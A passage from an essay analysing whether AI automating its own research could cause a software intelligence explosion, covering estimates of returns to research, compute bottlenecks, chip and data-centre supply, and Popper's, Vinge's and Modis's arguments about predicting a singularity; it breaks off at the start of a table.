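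They also had to guess how far software could improve before reaching its limits. By one estimate, a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and they assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10²⁸. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a gain of about 10,000-fold. They thought AI could go well beyond that, because a brain sees little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant material and is limited by biology. In total, they allowed for gains of 10⁶-fold to 10¹⁶-fold. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

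Davidson and Houlden estimated a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, with gains from both compute and software. Because they credited software with half of recent progress, fitting three years into one would take six years' worth of software progress, or about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute.

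The feedback loop contributes little to these two probabilities. Suppose software progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there for a year. Fitting three years of progress into that year would need a speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60% chance under the range they assumed. Fitting in ten years would need a speed-up of 20, which has a 17% chance. With their central values, progress accelerates only for the first sixth of the way to the limits and then slows down. The loop matters much more over shorter periods. The simulation gave about a 40% chance of fitting three years of progress into four months, whereas the initial speed-up alone would give about 20%.

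The forecast depends heavily on how much faster research would go when AI first took it over. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a rough calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. They also tested a version in which every new generation of AI must be trained from scratch, so training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up. The results hardly changed, but only because the model lets developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs.

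Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that a "software-only singularity" is feasible at roughly 50%, which he defined as software gains worth more than about five years of ordinary algorithmic progress. He estimated that algorithms had been improving about 3.5-fold a year, while researchers' labour grew 1.6-fold and compute 4-fold. A reader corrected his calculation and got an r of about 0.9 if only labour can grow, just too low for an explosion. But r rises to 1.8, high enough for one, if a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour, as Davidson thinks. The result therefore depends on a guess about this conversion. Greenblatt accepted the correction and thought Davidson's conversion was probably closer to the truth than his own.

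### Whether high returns could last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the weak point is the assumption that rapid growth will continue. He is willing to suppose that AI will approach human intelligence, but doubts that it will then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and a period of fast growth is not enough. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population, which implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

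Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, after inflation. By the 2000s the number was less than one. He also cites computer chip research, whose productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's Law going only by spending vastly more on labour and equipment.

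But the growth equation already includes diminishing returns, as β, and the chip figures show why they do not rule out self-sustaining improvement. Research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, or about 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5. Davidson's own estimates for computing hardware were similar, at 5 to 7. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, yet each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of performance. This did not lead to explosive growth, because chips could not do the research or build the factories themselves.

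Thorstad's point about *lasting* growth is stronger. All the estimates of r are based on past progress, and an explosion would have to go far beyond that. Eth and Davidson reply that there is no reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability, since people were the first species clever enough to do science and probably not the cleverest possible. This is a good argument that software has room to improve, but r could fall below 1 long before software gets near the limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that r declines steadily, and they admit that this could be badly wrong in either direction.

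Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. The pattern in chess ratings also holds for Go, weather forecasting and predicting the shapes of proteins. A billionfold improvement in A may not make an AI anywhere near a billion times as intelligent. Ord similarly says that if A measures only how efficiently an AI runs, the models describe a "labour explosion", with more and more workers of the same ability.

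Even if each doubling made an AI better by the same small amount, its ability could rise faster and faster, because the doublings could speed up. In the example with r at 1.4, the first ten doublings take 35 months, the next ten take less than nine months and the ten after that take about two. Thorstad's objections therefore count more against the idea of godlike machines within days or weeks than against Davidson and Houlden's forecast, in which three years of progress in one year is likely but ten years' worth is not.

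### Work that AI cannot do

The growth equation assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still had to do some of it, they could slow down the rest. Thorstad, borrowing from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, argues that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast.

Tadepalli built a model to test how serious this would be. In the model, AI must improve in two ways at once. It must run on less computing power, or the fixed stock of chips cannot supply enough AI labour. It must also learn to do more of the tasks, or the work left to human researchers will slow the rest. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion to occur.

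For running costs he got 1.07. Software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than the staff of leading laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold. Unlike most earlier estimates, his efficiency figure is based partly on the falling price of *running* models that reach a fixed score on a science test.

Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over new tasks. He assumed that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he calculated that each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The human researchers can then concentrate on what is left. He estimated r for this process at 3.45, even though he counted only the 46% of progress in time horizons that came from software.

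Tadepalli then drew each number at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, AI learned new tasks fast enough but did not get cheaper fast enough, and in 7% the reverse happened. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose. But it suggests that leftover human tasks are less of an obstacle than many critics think. The greatest uncertainty was how fast AI gets cheaper to run. Explosions occurred in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of that range and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth.

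The model assumes that the human share of the work keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. If a tenth of the work always needed people, an explosion would eventually have to stop. By Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory could then do at most ten times as much research as its people could do alone, if extra work on one task could never make up for a shortage on another. Under his central assumption about how far extra work can make up for a shortage, the limit would be about 370 times. A permanent human role might therefore end an explosion only after research had sped up enormously. The time horizons are also based on tasks with clear scores, and AI may take longer to learn the parts of research that are difficult to score, such as deciding which problem to work on.

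### If training runs stop growing

The latest findings on software progress push estimates of r both up and down. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho notes that earlier calculations for language models assumed efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, but he now thinks 10-fold is closer. That is 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6. If the estimate of research effort stays the same, r roughly doubles, and an explosion looks much more likely.

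But some of those gains appeared only because developers kept training larger models, so they would stop in a software intelligence explosion. By the estimate in the previous section, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 if training runs had stayed small. Reducing r in the same proportion would lower the figure for language models from 1.9 to about 1.0, the threshold. This is only a rough guide, because the two estimates cover different periods and the effect of scale comes from a long extrapolation.

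Ho concluded that an explosion is less likely than he had thought before the review, but he still gave about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. AI researchers might find improvements that work well without larger training runs, but Ho suspects that these are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. However, people have had less reason to look while they could get better models by buying more chips. If much of the recent progress came from better training data, and if the benefits of that data do not depend on ever-larger models, AI researchers could also continue that work on the chips they already had.

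## Whether a shortage of compute would stop a software-driven explosion

The growth equation behind r includes researchers but not the computers they use to test their ideas. Many machine learning ideas sound good but fail when tested, and testing them takes compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, ask how much faster AI would progress with a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers. If these AIs had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

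Even without more chips, AI systems doing AI research could make better use of the ones they had by choosing the most informative experiments and stopping failures early. That might make progress much faster for a while. But once they were getting all they could out of the chips, they could not run more experiments, and progress would become slower and slower because ideas get harder to find.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

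Economists often use this formula for how two inputs combine:

F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is research effort, K is compute and L is labour, whether human or AI. If K and L are both set to 1 today, F also starts at 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other.

If ρ is above 0, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, like ovens and bakers. With one oven, a second baker may help a great deal, but a twentieth adds almost nothing. If ρ is exactly 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Extra labour then always helps, but less and less. With α at 0.5 and the same compute, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the research effort.

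When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, all that remains is

maximum F = α^(1/ρ)

If α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so research could never go more than 32 times as fast, however many AI researchers there were. The table shows how quickly the speed-up approaches its ceiling when α is 0.5.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
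|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI used a figure of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end early. Other estimates, from the wider economy, range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 100.

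A ceiling on F also determines whether an explosion can last. Once F stops rising, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, and there is little sign of that.

Even without a ceiling, compute can hold the loop back. In the Cobb–Douglas case, r must be multiplied by 1 − α, because labour grows and compute does not. Ho and Whitfill set α equal to the share of research money that a company spends on compute, which they guess is about two-thirds. That cuts every estimate of r to about a third, so their figure for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1.

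They also estimated r from OpenAI's own growth. Its compute spending doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times. With compute weighted twice as heavily as staff, research effort doubled 1.66 times a year while software efficiency doubled 1.6 times, so r is about 0.96, or 0.32 after the cut. If software efficiency has grown 10-fold a year, as Ho now thinks, the two figures become 2.0 and 0.67. With the cut, the loop would still be too weak, unless better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Davidson thinks this roughly doubles r, which would be just enough.

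### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that the economic estimates of ρ are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but an explosion would change it by many factors of ten, a range over which nobody has tested the formula.

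The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much AI progress would speed up if a company's researchers were all as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was a factor of six. If that is right, better researchers could reach the ceiling implied by a ρ of −0.4 without any increase in their number.

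Estimates of ρ over long periods tend to be closer to 0 than estimates over a year or two, perhaps because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. That takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. In an extreme case he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an unlimited number of AIs could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so run experiments with no other hardware. This is impossible in practice because the AIs would need chips to think with, but it shows that the ceiling cannot be a strict law.

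His most important argument is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability, and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to the formula then double, so F doubles too, whatever ρ is. The shortage of compute would no longer matter, and an explosion would again depend only on whether r is above 1.

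A sceptic can reply that experiments on older models teach researchers little about future ones. Suppose a useful experiment has to be at least 1% of the size of the largest training run a laboratory can carry out. Better software makes the experiment and the largest run more productive by the same factor, so with the same hardware the laboratory still can't run any more experiments of that relative size.

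Davidson doubts that experiments need to be so large. He notes that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to their size, yet software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that the number of large experiments does not strictly limit software progress worldwide, but weaker evidence about a leading company, which could maintain its own number of large experiments by buying a bigger share of the chips.

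Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which he reached mostly by working backwards from the maximum speed-up. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited clever help, he found a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. Someone who expects less from such help could accept a lower maximum, which he grants would be a reasonable position to explore.

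He also argues that the exact value within his range matters little until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter somewhat sooner, since in the table a thousandfold workforce gives a speed-up of 32 at one end of the range and 10 at the other, though even a tenfold speed-up would be enormous. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

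### What AI companies' spending shows

Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and how companies have responded is some evidence about ρ. If compute and labour are substitutes, a company should spend a growing share of its research budget on compute as the price falls. If they are complements, it should buy more compute per researcher but spend a shrinking share of its budget on compute, because it needs people to use the extra chips.

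Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year, to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 2% more of it per employee, σ is 2. Compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

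The first version, which uses plain compute, gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that AI labour could easily replace compute and that there would be no ceiling. The second version measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, where the size of an experiment keeps pace with the company's largest models. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

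A hypothetical company shows how the same facts can support both answers. The price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and the company starts to use ten times as much research compute per employee. Use has risen tenfold after a halving in price, so σ appears to be about 3.3. But the company's largest training run has also grown tenfold, and a useful experiment has to use 1% of that run's compute. Each experiment now needs ten times the compute at half the price, so it costs five times as much. Despite the higher price, the company runs as many experiments per employee as before. It has not replaced any of them with labour, so σ appears to be 0.

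A statistical reason to prefer the second version is that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not happen if plain compute were the right measure. But the second version depends more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the ratio of experiments to staff varies only with staff numbers.

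The assumption also looks wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate by Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently, but the gap between them is very large.

The first version is not very stable either. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, and with a different way of calculating compute prices, it falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar. But a σ of 0.89 would make the inputs complements, though it is too close to 1 to be sure. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and, with α at 0.5, a ceiling of roughly 330. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, describes their findings as inconclusive.

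Experiments inside AI companies would provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. They also suggest testing how well results from small training runs carry over to large ones. The second test bears on the disagreement because near-frontier experiments would stop being scarce if AI researchers learned to draw reliable conclusions from much smaller runs. However, this test requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the much cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

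### How strong the loop is now

Another approach is to skip the formula and measure how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* multiplies three numbers, holding compute fixed:

strength of the loop = 1 × s × 6.5

The 1 means that software efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, since each has roughly tripled every year. The 6.5 comes from the published relation between training compute and Epoch AI's capability index, in which a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The unknown s is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is above 1, which requires s to be above 0.15, so each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive.

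Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point raises productivity by 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The loop would then be just under 60% as strong as it needs to be.

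The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering does not speed up the rest of research equally. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year in which AI's contribution was increasing, so the latest models may add more per point.

The value of 1 is just as uncertain, because it relies on the older estimate that software improves 3-fold a year. With Ho's 10-fold figure and the same growth in research effort, the value becomes about 2.1, and s only has to exceed 7%. By that calculation, the loop would already be strong enough. This method does not settle the question yet, but it replaces an argument about ρ with quantities that companies could measure and publish.

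### Compute for experiments and compute for training

Arguments about "the compute bottleneck" often mix up two objections. The first is that a shortage of compute for experiments limits how fast researchers can find better software. The formula for F and the estimates of σ apply to this objection. The second is that a shortage of compute for the final training run may limit how much that software helps, because the benefit of some improvements, such as the switch to transformers, depends on scale.

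Better research methods reduce the compute needed for experiments, but not necessarily the compute needed to benefit from a new design. If AI researchers could predict the result of every experiment without running it, they would need no experimental compute. But a design that shows its full benefit only with 100 times the compute of today's largest training run would still have to wait for the chips.

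Some forecasts of very fast progress already account for the first objection. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter pointed out that the scenario *AI 2027* and its authors' later forecasting model assume that compute for experiments will be a major bottleneck, so showing that experiments will be scarce does not refute them. Other models leave out both objections. Tadepalli's model, for example, covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

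A company can move chips from one use to another, but the gain is limited. If 90% of its research and development compute goes to experiments, it could make its final training run ten times larger by giving up experiments altogether. It could do this only once, and at the 5-fold yearly growth of recent years, the run would have reached that size in about 17 months anyway.

AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The formula treats labour and compute as separate inputs, but if the stock of chips is fixed, any chip used to run an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments. A company would have to find the best way to divide its chips between the two uses. The speed-ups in the table assume that it gives up no experiments.

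### Explosions that include better chips

All of these limits assume a fixed stock of hardware. AI could increase the compute available for research by designing better chips or helping to build more of them. Since doubling both inputs doubles F, the ceiling would rise in exact proportion to that compute.

Design is the quicker of the two. Engineers do most of the design work on computers, and Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to lay out parts of its own AI chips since 2020. Existing factories can also make chips with better designs. Davidson estimates r for computing hardware at 5 to 7, far above the threshold.

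But a finished chip design adds no computing power until the chips have been made, which takes months, and installed in data centres. This delay applies to every generation, as it did in the speed explosion. New chips also replace old ones only gradually. A software explosion that took three months could end before the first chip designed during it left the factory.

Recent chips show how much design can add. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, because newer chips run agents better than their raw arithmetic speed suggests. In the formula, this adds more to L than to K, so it would help less if a company were short of experiments.

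### Explosions that include more chips

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown about 6-fold in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

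If a company's research compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise by only about 26% in three months, so the stock of chips would be nearly fixed during a very short explosion. Over several years, the growth would matter a great deal. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling on research speed would rise from 5.7 to 14 after one year and 35 after two. But ideas would keep getting harder to find, so software progress would settle at a pace set by the growth of compute, as it may have done in the past, rather than explode. If only near-frontier experiments count, the ceiling would not rise at all unless research compute grew faster than the largest training runs.

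For AI to speed up the supply itself, it would have to shorten some long waits. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a developer has to wait for more compute, depending on how much it wants to invest:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
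| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. Longer waits also delay the evidence investors want before they pay for the next expansion. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until about 2035.

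So far the leading developers have not slowed down in this way. The electrical power of OpenAI's computers rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold. The supply of chips is growing more slowly, so part of the two companies' growth must come from taking a larger share of the chips. They cannot keep doing this for long, because the five leading developers already have a large part of the world's AI compute.

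The waits can also be shortened. A data centre the size of Colossus usually takes one to two years to build, but Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus in 122 days. AI might plan such projects better, and robots might eventually do some of the building. But speeding up one step helps only until another becomes the slowest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that factories could have made more processors in 2025, but there was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit.

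Power and land are also limits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even a million AI engineers could not make a town accept a power station by designing a better one.

Someone also has to pay for this growth in supply. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five of the largest American technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations during the third quarter. They can borrow the difference for a time, but after that, supply can grow at this pace only if AI earns far more money, through the loop from revenue to data centres that Altman described. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3-fold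 a year, so the loop is working for individual companies. There is much less evidence of it in the whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

The loops through software and money can add up to an explosion even if neither is strong enough alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds their strengths together, and progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1. If the software loop is now at just under 0.6, the loops through revenue, chips and data would have to supply only a little over 0.4. But the combined process could not run as fast as software alone. If builders waited for each round of new chip factories to pay for the next, and each round took four years, every round would have to supply about 39 times as much new computing power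 as the last to match today's growth of 2.5-fold a year. Faster growth would require investors to order factories years before they knew whether AI would earn enough to keep them in use.

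## Why paradigm shifts undermine prediction

A forecast of a singularity can be wrong about the date, the speed or the outcome, and getting one right does not guarantee the others. Seismologists cannot say when the next great earthquake will hit Tokyo, but they know the shaking will last minutes. Similarly, voters know the date of an election before they know who will win.

Writers who call the singularity unpredictable often take an argument about one of these and apply it to all three. Of the four main arguments, the philosopher Karl Popper's is about discoveries, Vinge's is about minds smarter than ours, and the other two are about how little anyone can learn from the early part of a growth curve.

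### Predicting a discovery

Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* against theories, Marxism above all, that claim to predict history scientifically. In the preface of 1957 he gave an argument that comes down to three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what future knowledge will contain.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

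Popper found the second step, that we cannot predict the growth of our knowledge, convincing in itself. The essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes his remark that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who had predicted the transformer in full detail in 2010 would have invented it seven years early. Popper also worked out a formal proof, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof was meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

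A singularity would depend on new knowledge more than almost any other event, so the argument seems to apply to it especially strongly. But the argument only rules out predicting what a discovery will contain. It may still be possible to estimate when a discovery will happen, or the rate at which discoveries arrive. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Long before anyone had designed a transformer, Moravec likewise expected learning programs to beat hand-written ones.

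Mises Wire also finds a gap in the logic. If "future knowledge" means whatever we don't yet know, then by definition we don't know it, but that does not show how much of it there will be. Similarly, a teacher cannot prove that a class will fail some questions by pointing out that nobody knows the answers they don't know. Unforeseen discoveries will very probably matter, but we infer this from experience, not from the definition.

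Estimating a rate of discovery works best with a long record of similar discoveries. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 ideas a year and one in 50 works. Its managers can expect about four successes next year, with only a 2% chance of none, even though they can't predict what those successes will be. Paradigm shifts are much rarer. Even if a forecaster knew that they arrived at random, once every 20 years on average, there would still be a 10% chance that the next would come within about two years and a 10% chance that it would take more than 46.

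The date of a singularity is much easier to estimate if it requires only more of what laboratories already do than if it requires a new paradigm. Popper's position allows the first kind of forecast, since he did not object to predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

### Predicting a smarter mind

Vinge's argument is about the outcome. His 1993 essay, also circulated as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, describes how science fiction writers came to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable quite soon.

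The argument that people cannot foresee what will happen after machines surpass human intelligence depends on two premises. The first is that the machines' decisions and discoveries will then drive events. The second is that no mind can work out in advance what a much more intelligent one will do, because if it could, it would be just as intelligent.

Faster thinking alone would not make the future unpredictable. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and thought the profound difference would come from better kinds of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

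One objection is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can be nearly certain of losing. In *Singularity*, a debate on an internet mailing list in September 1998, Hal Finney suggested that we might predict some of a superior mind's behaviour, just as ants successfully predict some of ours. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. Vinge had settled on the narrower claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and Hanson found it hard to object much to that.

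The narrower claim is hard to dispute, but it still leaves much that people can predict. How much depends on whether anyone knows the machines' goals. The prediction about Deep Blue is easy because its programmers built it to win at chess. If nobody has checked the goals of a far more capable system, people can expect it to achieve them and still have no idea what the world will look like afterwards.

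The argument applies only once the smarter minds exist, so it doesn't make the date unpredictable. Relying largely on the steady progress of hardware, Vinge himself said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. But he expected the moment itself to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who might protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

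### Curves that look alike

Popper's second complaint about historical prophets was that they confused trends with laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a scientific law is universal, but a trend may change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, but neither is true of human society.

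This leads to an argument about extrapolation:

1. Anyone who extrapolates a trend assumes that the process behind it will stay the same.
2. A paradigm shift replaces that process with one that has different limits and a different rate of improvement.
3. Data from before the shift contain little information about the new limits or the new rate.
4. So a forecast that extends the old data will probably go wrong if there is a paradigm shift.

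Max Daniel, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that AI forecasts differed only in degree from climate forecasts, which scientists make for the year 2100. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, whereas Moore's Law is only a trend. This is right about Moore's Law, but climate scientists also have to assume how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which they can't derive from physical laws. They publish separate projections for different assumptions, and AI forecasters can do the same.

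Even without a paradigm shift, forecasters may not be able to tell from early data what kind of process produced it. The table compares an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, an exponential curve that doubles every year, and a hyperbolic curve, (1 − t/30)^(−19), that reaches infinity in year 30.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 3.7 |
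| 3 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 2,217 |
| 15 | 970 | 32,768 | 524,288 |

The three processes never differ by more than about 8% over the first five years. Few measurements of technological progress are accurate enough to tell them apart, even though one is about to level off and another is heading for a mathematical singularity.

The physicist Theodore Modis used the likeness between the first two curves against Kurzweil. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, held that every exponential curve in a real growth process is part of some S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated when the difference should become visible. For the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the matching exponential is higher by

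p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the fraction of the ceiling that growth has reached. The gap is 3% when p is 3%, 15% when p is 13%, and 100% at the halfway point. Modis thought most people would call a 15% gap significant. Until then, growth that is heading for a ceiling seven or eight times its present level can pass for an exponential.

Modis concluded that Kurzweil's trends had at most about 14-fold growth left, too little for a singularity. The formula alone doesn't give this limit, because data that still look exponential are as compatible with a ceiling 8,000 times higher as with one eight times higher. Modis also had to assume that a growth process cannot seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its final size. He supported this assumption with a few examples and a comparison with tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat while the seedlings are small.

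Theodore Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. A curve he fitted to data up to 1988 had AIDS levelling off at 2.3% of American deaths, and the figures for the next ten years agreed with it. But he expected the number of transistors in a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before reaching its limit in the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion, and by 2023 Apple was selling a laptop processor with 92 billion, about 30 times as many. He also expected the share of people using the internet outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to 33% in ten years and then pause, but about two-thirds of the world's population was online by 2024.

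American oil production, which Modis used as a model case, shows how a new technique can make an S-curve forecast wrong. Cumulative production fitted an exponential well until 1951, then bent into an S-curve that was close to its ceiling when he wrote. On that curve, annual output would have kept falling. Instead it more than doubled between 2008 and 2024, because drillers had learned to combine horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which opened up rock that earlier methods could not exploit.

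The choice of starting date also matters. When Modis fitted an S-curve to the world's population since 1900, the curve was already bending towards its ceiling. When he used data since the year 0, growth had covered only 23% of the distance to a ceiling that it would reach around 2700. He estimated that this second ceiling could be off by up to 75% in either direction. Fitting an S-curve to early data is therefore a poor way to predict when exponential growth will end.

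### Growth that feeds on itself

If AI improves AI, even a forecaster who knew for certain which type of curve applied could not predict when the process would reach its end point. The speed of progress would depend on how far progress had already gone, so a slight difference in the strength of this feedback would compound over time, and nobody can measure that strength precisely.

In the growth equation for software, the strength of the feedback is λ − β, or δ for short, and each doubling takes 2^(−δ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes T, infinitely many of them take

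T + T × 2^(−δ) + T × 2^(−2δ) + … = T ÷ (1 − 2^(−δ))

provided δ is above zero. The table starts from a first doubling of six months.

| δ | Growth in the first year | Years to about 1,000-fold | Years to about a millionfold | Years to the end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
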